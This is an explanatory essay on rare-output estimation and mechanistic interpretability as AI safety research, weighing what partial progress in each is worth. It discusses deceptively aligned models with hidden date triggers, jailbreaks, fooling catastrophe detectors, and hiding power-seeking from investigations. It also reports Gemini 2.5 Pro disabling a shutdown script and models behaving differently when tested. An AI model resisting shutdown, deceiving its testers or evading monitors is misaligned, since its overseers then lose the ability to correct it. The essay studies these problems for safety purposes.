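# Partial progress in estimating rare AI outputs and in mechanistic interpretability: what each is worth if it only half succeeds

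## The two research programs and what half success means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples. To process an input, each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called internal values, or activations. After training, the weights are fixed and only the internal values change from one input to the next.

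A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is easy to compute for one prompt and one reply, but nobody can directly compute the total over every harmful reply to every prompt that users might send.

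*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Two research programs look inside the network to make it safer. Low-probability estimation aims to work out how often a model produces a given output when that output is too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations into parts that people can understand. Neither is close to its goal and either may stop well short of it, so it matters how useful each would be if left unfinished.

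### Why testing misses rare failures

An input distribution specifies how likely each possible input is. It might describe the messages people send to a chatbot in a week, or random strings of hexadecimal characters. The usual way to measure a failure rate is naive sampling, which means drawing inputs from the distribution, running the model on each and counting the failures.

If a failure has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. In 10,000 runs, a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 stays hidden about 90% of the time, and one with a probability of one in a trillion stays hidden almost always. In both cases, the estimated rate is usually zero. Ten thousand clean runs are still evidence against more common failures, since a failure with a probability of 3 in 10,000 would appear at least once about 95% of the time. They provide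 almost no information about rarer ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) puts the useful limit at around $1/n$ and notes that far below it, a sample average cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of runs, so even a billion runs would probably miss a failure much rarer than one in a billion.

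Such small probabilities can matter partly because a model may answer so many queries. A failure that occurs once in a billion queries will probably escape testing, but a service that answers ten billion queries will produce about ten such failures on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that large-scale use can make an improbable event certain to happen eventually.

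A change in the inputs can do far more damage than an increase in their number. Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, prompts people write to get around a model's safeguards. A string of words that works may almost never appear in random text, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has led the work on estimation. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* considers a more troubling case, a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well when its inputs resemble training and badly when they resemble deployment. Hilton gives a toy version in a recorded talk, *Low probability estimation*. The model internally estimates the current year from dates in its input. If its estimate is before 2032, it does what its developers want; otherwise, it does something else entirely. A tester could change the dates on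 old newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details clash with the new dates.

Hilton proposes testing the model on a broad distribution of inputs instead of looking for one convincing fake. The tester randomizes the president's name and every other detail that might reveal that the input is fake, in the hope that some combination sets off the trigger. ARC calls a distribution "wide enough" if it gives at least a small probability to any input that might occur in deployment. The right combination will be extraordinarily rare, so the tester estimates its tiny probability instead of searching for it. Someone still has to choose the distribution. When listeners pressed Hilton on this, he replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, also depends on someone imagining plausible situations. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't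 make the distribution any easier to choose.

### Low-probability estimation: estimates and bounds

The formal problem is short. Given a model $M$, an input distribution $D$ and a function $C$ that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

The function $C$ is the catastrophe detector, and this line of research assumes that someone supplies it. This is a large assumption, and Hilton grants that fully solving the formal problem would leave open how to define the catastrophe. ARC suggests that $C$ can be more flexible than it looks. For example, it could ask a second language model a question about the output and read the answer.

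One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights the results. If the new distribution makes some input a thousand times likelier, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method still has to find some failures, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate, at $2^{-256}$, by treating the output bits as fair coin flips.

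Activation extrapolation avoids the search by running the model on ordinary inputs, fitting a probability distribution to the internal values and estimating the rare event's probability from the tail. ARC hopes eventually to produce mechanistic estimates, deduced from a network's weights and structure without averaging test runs. Hilton sketches how an algorithm of this sort might handle the 2032 model. Suppose the algorithm finds three neurons that each detect one sign of the later date, and finds that the bad behavior follows when all three fire together. It can then count that combination as possible without an example of an input that causes it.

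Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between an estimate and a bound. Suppose each of the three neurons fires on exactly one input in 10,000. If they fire independently, all three fire together on one input in a trillion, which is a reasonable estimate. But they might all respond to the same feature of the text and fire together on one input in 10,000. They cannot fire together more often than any one of them fires, so one in 10,000 is a bound, a number the true probability is guaranteed not to exceed. The estimate is a hundred million times smaller, but the true probability could be higher than it.

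ARC set out its theory of such estimates in November 2022. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit common in mathematics: with no information about how two quantities are related, treat them as independent, and revise the answer if someone points out a connection. They wanted a "heuristic estimator", a program that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always return a best guess, where a proof checker stays agnostic until it has a complete proof. They had no satisfactory one. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have and knew of none that had them all; their own best candidate could return a negative number for the average of a square. Even a circuit with three inputs shows the danger of the simplest approach. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is on, and treating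 those gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64. The gates share an input, and the true probability is 16/64. Machine learning appears only in an appendix, with a warning that the proposed uses are not straightforward. So in 2022 the program had a definition of its problem and a reason to want a solution, but no method for a working language model. (ARC has since restated its hope as the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can be as accurate as sampling at equal cost, given suitable advice about the network's structure.)

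### Mechanistic interpretability

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The parts researchers look for are usually features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the internal values that tracks a recognizable concept, such as the color red or a person's name. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

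Researchers found that a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had learned to use Fourier transforms, a method few people would choose for adding numbers. Sharkey and colleagues want such knowledge to help people predict a network's behavior on new inputs, or monitor and change it. Researchers differ over how much of a network they must explain to do this. Ambitious interpretability aims for a near-complete account, while pragmatic interpretability uses whatever partial understanding helps with a concrete safety task.

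By the end of 2022, the field had worked examples and a good idea of why more would be hard to get. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". It traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Two months earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had examined a basic obstacle to this kind of work, which is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It showed in tiny artificial networks that this can happen when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, for instance five features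 arranged as the corners of a pentagon in a two-dimensional space. The features interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm if few are active at once. If large models do the same, researchers will not be able to understand them by studying one neuron at a time.

Christiano and colleagues had already compared the two approaches. Unlike a formal proof, both give conclusions that later findings may overturn. Interpretability produces explanations for people, while ARC's heuristic explanations (its term for the formal accounts that support estimates) are for a machine to check and need not be readable by people.

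### Four kinds of partial progress

Either program could fall short in several ways, and existing work already contains examples of each.

Researchers might explain only part of a network. The best activation extrapolation method that Wu and Hilton tested uses only the last hidden layer. It splits each set of internal values there into two uncorrelated pieces, then recombines pieces from different runs as though they were independent, so that $n$ real runs yield $n^2$ synthetic ones. It leaves the earlier layers unexplained. The GPT-2 circuit is also partial. It covers one behavior and includes only attention heads, although the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP layer after the first. MLP layers are the model's other main components.

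Success might also be limited to small or artificial networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They track the means, the correlations and some higher-order statistics of the internal values from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But the networks had random weights, so they lacked the learned structure that makes a real model hard to analyze. The natural example in interpretability is the superposition work by Elhage and colleagues, who say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

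A method can apply to a real language model and still be too rough for its purpose. Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers of one, two and four layers, with target outputs whose true probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, while the true values came from about four billion runs. The last-layer method did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling, and a simpler fit to a bell curve barely improved on guessing the same number every time. The tolerable error depends on how the estimate will be used. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can set off a false alarm or send auditors to the wrong place. A circuit is rough if its explanation has gaps. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit performed the task as well as the whole model, whether it included every part the model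 used, and whether it left out irrelevant parts. It failed the hardest of these tests. One complication was that backup heads take over the copying only when the usual heads are disabled, so disabling those heads changes the mechanism the experiment is meant to reveal.

Finally, the work may produce useful techniques even if the larger goal is unreachable. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another of a different width, which they call mechanistic distillation. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces the signal along a chosen route through a network with the signal from a different input and measures how the output changes. Other researchers can use path patching whether or not the account of the 26 heads is correct.

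### The payoff curve

The value of partial progress depends on how practical value grows as the work advances. It may rise steadily, so that half the work brings roughly half the benefit, or it may stay near zero until the work is almost complete and then climb steeply.

A simple model produces both shapes. Suppose that a network contains one dangerous mechanism and that researchers have explained a fraction $f$ of the network without knowing where the mechanism is. Their chance of having covered it is also $f$, so it rises in proportion to the amount explained. Suppose instead that a safety claim depends on correct accounts of 20 different parts, and that each account is right with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is $f^{20}$, which is about one in a million at $f = 0.5$, 12% at 0.9, and 82% at 0.99.

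The value of partial progress can depend on its use as well as on the research program. Researchers tracing one known fault need to understand the mechanism behind it and can ignore much of the rest of the model. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature in a model so that they could say it will never deliberately deceive anyone, but an incomplete list could omit a feature that matters for deception. Similarly, failure-rate estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten can still be used to rank two models whose rates differ by a factor of a thousand, but they cannot settle whether either model falls just below a strict safety limit.

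## The case for rare-output estimation

ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare failures mainly so that developers can train models to avoid them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple version of the plan. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several copies of an existing language model that investigate each output at length. One optimization process then searches for input distributions on which catastrophes are more likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. The detector may be far slower than the model, which would make it impractical to run on every output once the model is in use.

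A model more capable than the detector might find outputs that fool the detector. Even with a perfect detector, training needs repeated estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and sampling cannot provide them when catastrophes are very rare. ARC is working mostly on these estimates. To deal with fooled detectors, it hopes for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look acceptable for an unusual reason. Winer, an ARC researcher, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that he cannot say how this would work and suspects that none of his colleagues can either.

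Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2022 paper on heuristic estimators, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) presents the work as a backup in case existing safety methods stop working on more capable models. Ordinary training scores a model's behavior on the training inputs, so an honest model and a deceptive one that behave identically on those inputs get identical scores. Developers can change other details of training and hope that this favors the honest model, but Christiano thinks these methods could all fail together. An estimate deduced from a model's internal computation could give the two models different scores even when they behave identically, and developers could then use that difference to train against deception.

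### The matching sampling principle

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it outputs 1 only when all three conditions hold, and an analysis of the model and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent. The catastrophe then has a probability of $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$, and brute-force sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see it once. Sampling each condition separately would take about a million runs per condition, or $3 \times 10^6$ in total, which is fewer by a factor of about 300 billion. These run counts are only orders of magnitude, since a million runs would miss a one-in-a-million condition more than a third of the time. Requiring a hundred occurrences instead of one would multiply both totals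 by a hundred and leave their ratio unchanged.

The structure in a real network would be far more complicated than three independent conditions. A program would calculate the estimate from a heuristic explanation of that structure, and the explanation could be as large as the network.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's attempt to specify how well such a program should do on any network. It treats the model and the detector as one function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. According to the principle, each network architecture has an estimator $G$, and each setting of its weights has an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$. When $G$ is given the weights, the explanation and about as much computing time as $n$ runs of the network, its squared error should be no larger than the expected squared error from averaging $n$ random runs, which is the variance of the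 output divided by $n$.

This version has a loophole, because $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a question $c$, chosen at random, and the remaining input $x$. The estimator has to do well on average over the questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,n)-\mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\operatorname{Var}_x[f_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

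The explanation cannot depend on $c$, and it is too short to hold the answers to every possible question.

ARC also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, but has no formal definition of the term. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify most cases with confidence, though not yet in a way that outsiders could check. The central rule is that an estimator may not extrapolate from the cases it has seen to unseen ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with 100-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give $100/2^{100}$, because only a hundred of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs have been tested. ARC believes that if the network does output 1 on every input, there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator may answer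 1 once it has that explanation.

This would be a bad way to run an opinion poll, but it suits a model that might be deceptive, because developers should hesitate to extrapolate from such a model's good behavior in tests. Winer also applies the rule inside the network, so the estimator may not assume that two neurons correlated on 100 inputs are correlated on the rest.

ARC thinks such an estimator can match sampling because a surprising result ought to have a reason. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. The reason may be a shared input. If the explanation includes it, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the output is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no further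 reason. The explanation then lists the relevant bits, and the estimator uses its computing time to check the combinations.

The 10-bit case also shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it must treat the others as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest gain compared with the three-condition example.

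For rare failures, matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and the budget is 10,000 runs. Sampling has an expected squared error of about $10^{-13}$. A program that always answered zero would have a much smaller squared error, $10^{-18}$, but would be useless to developers. ARC's case therefore also depends on its hope that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure that the explanation can use.

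Developers also have to be able to find the explanation. Under ARC's "train and explain" variant of the principle, a second program can build $\pi$ while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. Winer argues for watching the training instead of waiting for the finished network, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. Later inspection of weights scrambled like this would fail, but a program that had recorded each structure as training added it would not need to unscramble them.

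### One explanation for the whole network

In an earlier version of ARC's plan, an estimator $G(X \mid \pi)$ took a particular quantity $X$, such as a failure rate, and an argument $\pi$ about it. ARC still had to work out what to explain. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting the two. ARC had no method for directing the search for good explanations, so a program doing the search might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

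Christiano thinks ARC no longer needs one. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, he describes a family of estimators,

$$G_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $m$ is the computing budget and $\pi$ is a single explanation of the whole network, learned during training. For a network with random weights, $\pi$ can be empty and the estimator works from the weights alone, as in the method that Wu and colleagues tested. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps to answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question might need some additional advice, about as long as the question itself.

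The explanation is supposed to cover all the structure the network has learned. It leaves out the many unstructured details, like the 49% in the circuit example, and the estimator handles those by computing for longer. Raising $m$ should therefore improve the estimates without changing $\pi$.

The new plan is also stricter about what needs an explanation. In 2025, ARC was willing to accept some facts about pure computation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as empirical regularities that needed no explanation. Christiano found this worrying, because the same reasoning might justify accepting "the model tells the truth" without explanation. ARC now wants to explain everything about a well-defined computation. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, the estimator should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than someone could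 by playing a batch of games.

ARC would still have to learn facts about the outside world from data, because no analysis of a model's weights will show why "Obama" so often follows "Barack". It would prefer simple facts and then deduce the model's behavior from them. Winer argues that the data can be treated more leniently than the model, because training has heavily optimized the model's weights to look good to developers, and possibly to fool them, but has not optimized the world that produces the data. So a developer can safely count, for example, how many users ask for help with homework. Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

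In his account, the complete system would include a program that monitors training, detects new structure and turns it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs to calculate the chance of catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that chance. The estimators are the most advanced part. ARC has no settled way to express structure as advice, and Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example. He also calls the question of what behavior to reward the most neglected part of the agenda.

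Christiano says that success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When a simulation of billiard balls or a count of prime numbers gives a surprising result, mathematicians and physicists nearly always work out why eventually. Neural networks have been an exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of math problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. Christiano thinks that such networks differ only in complexity from the systems people have already explained. The second bet, which he considers much riskier, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network.

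### What an unfinished estimator could offer

Hilton bases his hopes on a goal short of the full plan. In a 2025 reply to Matolcsi, speaking for himself, he wrote that the best case for ARC's research was a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would quite likely be useful for something, and probably for a lot, for the same reason one would expect a complete reverse-engineering of a network to be useful. Estimating rare failures would test the framework, and ARC could revise its plans for using the results. Techniques discovered along the way partly motivated him, but he did not base his case on them.

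Matolcsi asked Hilton for an application that did not first require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that any realistic safety application would require solving it, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only candidate they had found was estimating the probability of a mathematically defined catastrophe on a mathematically defined input distribution, and they did not find it especially compelling. This weakens the case for stopping at the framework, because a framework that could explain only networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a considerable scientific achievement but have no obvious safety use. Hilton still expected the problem of real data to become more concrete once researchers had a framework.

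Estimates might also help before their absolute values are accurate. Matolcsi describes developers using an estimate as "a number you can make go down". They search for input distributions on which the estimate is relatively high, then train the model until it falls. These distributions do not have to resemble what users will send. An estimator that is always ten times too low would still show whether training was reducing the risk. An error that varies between versions of the model is more dangerous, because the estimate could fall while the risk stays the same.

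Matolcsi doubts ARC's larger agenda, but he thinks this idea is promising and that even work with much simpler tools could be fairly useful. He is less impressed by ARC's usual answer to the objection that accurate estimates are impossible, which is that ARC only needs to know the probabilities "as well as the model does". A model waiting for a rare signal presumably has some expectation of how often the signal will occur, and recovering that expectation would be valuable. But Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what ARC means by the phrase and still could not explain it.

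Rare-output estimation also has less demanding uses. Hilton says that black-box estimation methods could be useful even if they fail in the worst cases. Wu and colleagues hope that, with further work, their approach will make training much more efficient when rare events account for most of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

Christiano sets a much higher standard. When a reader asked how detailed ARC's explanations would be, he replied that ARC wants exhaustive, fine-grained understanding. He expects to keep that level of detail as networks get larger by spending more compute on them. He is prepared to give up on a method if it scales worse than training does. ARC does not yet meet this standard even for the simplest networks. Christiano says that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone.

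He sees the risk of early failure as an advantage of the plan. Because the technical bet is specific, he thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Researchers who cannot explain a well-defined computation can no longer dismiss it as an empirical regularity. An early failure would free them to work on something else, but it would not give developers a usable estimator. It would also be better evidence about how hard explanations are to find than about whether they exist, since a year of failed attempts could have missed one.

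Another reader asked Christiano what success would look like for a chess program. He answered that the estimator should be able to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in certain games, the estimator would give it a lower chance of winning them, because a full explanation has to include the mechanism behind the bad play. However, its output would not show that the program was not trying to win.

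An attempt to seize power would show up in the same indirect way. Developers would estimate the probability that an investigation of the current incident would find something horribly wrong, and that probability would jump when the attempt began. A model that could hide its actions from the investigation might escape notice. Christiano suggests asking instead what a large investigation would find if developers first shut down all the AI systems, but he says that even this would be far from bulletproof.

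Hilton and Christiano would therefore judge an unfinished method differently, and a developer who only wanted a training signal might disagree with both. Suppose a method's estimates are usually within a factor of ten of the truth. For a network with a billion parameters, it takes as much compute as training. Each time the network grows tenfold, the method's compute relative to training also grows tenfold, so at a trillion parameters it takes a thousand times as much compute as training. Developers of small models might be able to train against its estimates immediately. Hilton could count it as progress if the theory behind it applied convincingly to real networks. Christiano would be ready to drop it because it could never scale to the largest models.

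Hilton and Christiano also differ over when to tackle real data. In 2025, Hilton thought it was worth doing some work on empirical regularities alongside formal explanations. Christiano would set them aside until ARC succeeds or fails at explaining networks in well-defined computational settings, which would delay any application to a model trained on real text.

They are closer on accuracy than they seem. Christiano wants a complete explanation of what the network has learned, but he accepts that an estimate will be rough when $m$ is small. If the explanation is complete, developers can improve the estimate by using more compute. But if it leaves out a mechanism that causes catastrophes, the estimate could stay far too low with any feasible amount of compute.

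## The case for interpretability

An explanation that people can read may be useful before anyone can calculate a failure rate from it. Interpretability researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse-engineering during 2025 and gave its reasons that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Within days, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing for himself, defended the goal of complete reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

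### Starting from a task

Nanda and his colleagues advise researchers to begin with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they recognize a test. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the real one. For instance, they might take a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test and try to remove the difference. A proxy task is good if success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

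They try the simplest methods first. They can change the prompt, or read the chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal values, or steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to those values. They develop more elaborate methods only if these fail.

The team used this approach to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. In the test, the model was solving a series of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They did not need to look at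 the model's internal values. The explanation may not apply to other models, though. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, and the DeepMind team could not investigate because those models are closed.

A proxy task can also test whether researchers have understood something. One project that the team supervised compared a model before and after training to reason at length. The two versions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. They had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This test did not require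 explaining how either model solves a problem. The team makes the same point about Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, despite a very incomplete understanding of its internals.

Disappointment with the ambitious work was one reason for the change. Earlier in 2025, Robert Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that split a model's internal values into many candidate features. It scored them on how accurately they rebuilt the original values from only a few features. The scores improved, but perfect accuracy seemed out of reach, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible.

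The team learned more by using the autoencoders on tasks. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that respond to names the model knows facts about. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for the purpose worked better.

These results led the team to think that some of a network's structure is understandable and explains the main features of its behavior, while a long tail of messy heuristics also matters for performance. The successes came from the understandable part, and the team is willing to ignore the rest or merely limit its effects.

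That is a reasonable way to investigate something a model has already done, but a poor way to rule out a rare failure, because the failure could come from the messy part. The team chooses its applications accordingly, and Google DeepMind describes the aim in a companion post as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, investigators want to know whether it was scheming or confused. For that they need evidence about one incident, not about what the model would do in every other situation.

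Proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly by spotting phrases like "I should lie now" but miss real strategic deception. One reader raised a similar worry about prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works very well on current models, but the reader expects more capable ones to detect the prefilled text. Another reader objected that Newton and Darwin could never have justified their work by its foreseeable uses. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to keep doing it. The team itself explores for about two weeks, then looks for a task that would confirm its findings.

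### Aiming for a full account

Gao compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they may give the wrong picture. A proper debugger shows the programmer the program's internal state, often exposing several false assumptions at once. A full account of a network would do the same for questions that behavior can hardly settle, such as whether a model is scheming. It should also be more useful for future models that differ greatly from today's. Gao thinks many pragmatic safety methods will definitely break at some point, and developers who know why a method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

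Gao expects the main benefit to come late. One milestone he has in mind is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a harmless OpenAI language model from 2018. Researchers could look for recurring patterns in it and use them to build an interpretable GPT-2, so a method that is far too expensive for the largest models can still contribute. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but he defends the work as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

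The clearest sign of progress so far is that circuits have become smaller. The 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. Gao's group now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand one of these smaller circuits in a day. The comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, while Gao's group trained new models to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that his group can extend the technique to existing models.

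Explaining one behavior helps explain the rest of a network only if the parts involved also produce other behaviors. According to a review by Sharkey and colleagues, the field rests on the hypothesis that networks handle new inputs by using the same computations for many inputs. If so, researchers who find a circuit using a few sentences should learn something about how the network handles a whole class of inputs. The review defines understanding broadly enough to fit both camps. Its criterion of predicting a network's behavior "even on arbitrary inputs" would suit Gao, while accomplishing "other practical goals" would suit Nanda, who co-wrote the review.

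One reader told Gao that full understanding was unattainable, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. The reader considered a weaker goal, being able to answer any particular question given plenty of time, but argued that a perfect answer would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete arguments, the reader could not see how his position differed from the pragmatists'. The reader still wanted the work to continue, since it seemed especially likely to produce new tools and to remain useful for very different models.

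Another reader argued for continuing to pursue deeper understanding. When developers optimize against an imperfect detector, they reward the model for hiding whatever the detector is meant to detect, so the detector becomes less useful the more they rely on it. A deeper understanding would let them correct the underlying problem, and might also be harder for a model to evade. If this is right, partial understanding can be useful immediately but only up to a limit, and the more ambitious work is a way to eventually get past that limit.

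### How much value a partial circuit keeps

An incomplete account of a network has a clear advantage over an incomplete estimate of how often it fails. Missing one mechanism can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude, but it does not make a correct description of another mechanism false. People can also read the description and test it by changing the network and checking whether the behavior changes as they predicted. This argument assumes that findings are local, readable and testable, and each assumption is only partly true.

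Locality would help most if a network consisted of many simple rules that researchers could study separately, because their knowledge would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of rules they explained. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* explores a hypothesis of this kind and suggests putting more effort into studying individual heuristics and circuits.

But a finding can also be local in a less helpful sense, because it may hold only for the kind of input researchers tested. A mathematician who read Gao's essay asked whether someone might explain a network's behavior on every small region of its inputs and still have no explanation that covered them all. Similarly, a partial finding can show that a mechanism inside the network affects the output without showing that nothing else does. Suppose researchers find a circuit that makes a model refuse to help build weapons. The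 circuit exists whatever the rest of the network does, but researchers can't predict from it alone that the model will refuse, because an unexamined mechanism might override it when, say, the request is in verse.

Readability depends partly on which parts researchers choose to show. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from his group's models are generally not nearly as easy to interpret as those in its circuits. The readable parts may also account for very little of what a model does. In the discussion below ARC's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024), Dmitry Vaintrob noted that sparse autoencoders find features that are easier to understand than those from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which internal values vary most. Another participant answered that each autoencoder feature covers only a tiny fraction of the model's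 work, and estimated that written explanations of the features from either method would recover about 0% of the compute used in training.

A circuit can be tested, unlike a story that is merely plausible, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gao's group tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values, taken over all the training data, and checking whether the model can still do the task. Averaging over only examples of the task would make the test easier to pass, because the averages would preserve whatever those examples have in common.

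A stricter test, causal scrubbing, swaps internal values between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao says the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics and try to raise the standard over time, so a circuit can pass current tests and still be wrong in ways that matter.

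Interventions can also mislead. Google DeepMind lists self-repair, the problem that the backup heads in the GPT-2 circuit caused, among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering. Steering can mislead because the pattern researchers add may have effects that its label doesn't describe. For example, a pattern added to stop a model from recognizing tests might also make it misbehave, and researchers could mistake that misbehavior for what the model would do on its own.

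Models that reason at length are even harder to test, because a small change to the reasoning can completely change the rest of it. One solution that Google DeepMind describes is to rerun the model 100 times from just before a sentence in the reasoning and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches the right answer in each case. The difference shows how much the sentence matters, but not what the network computed.

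### Many theories or one mathematical standard

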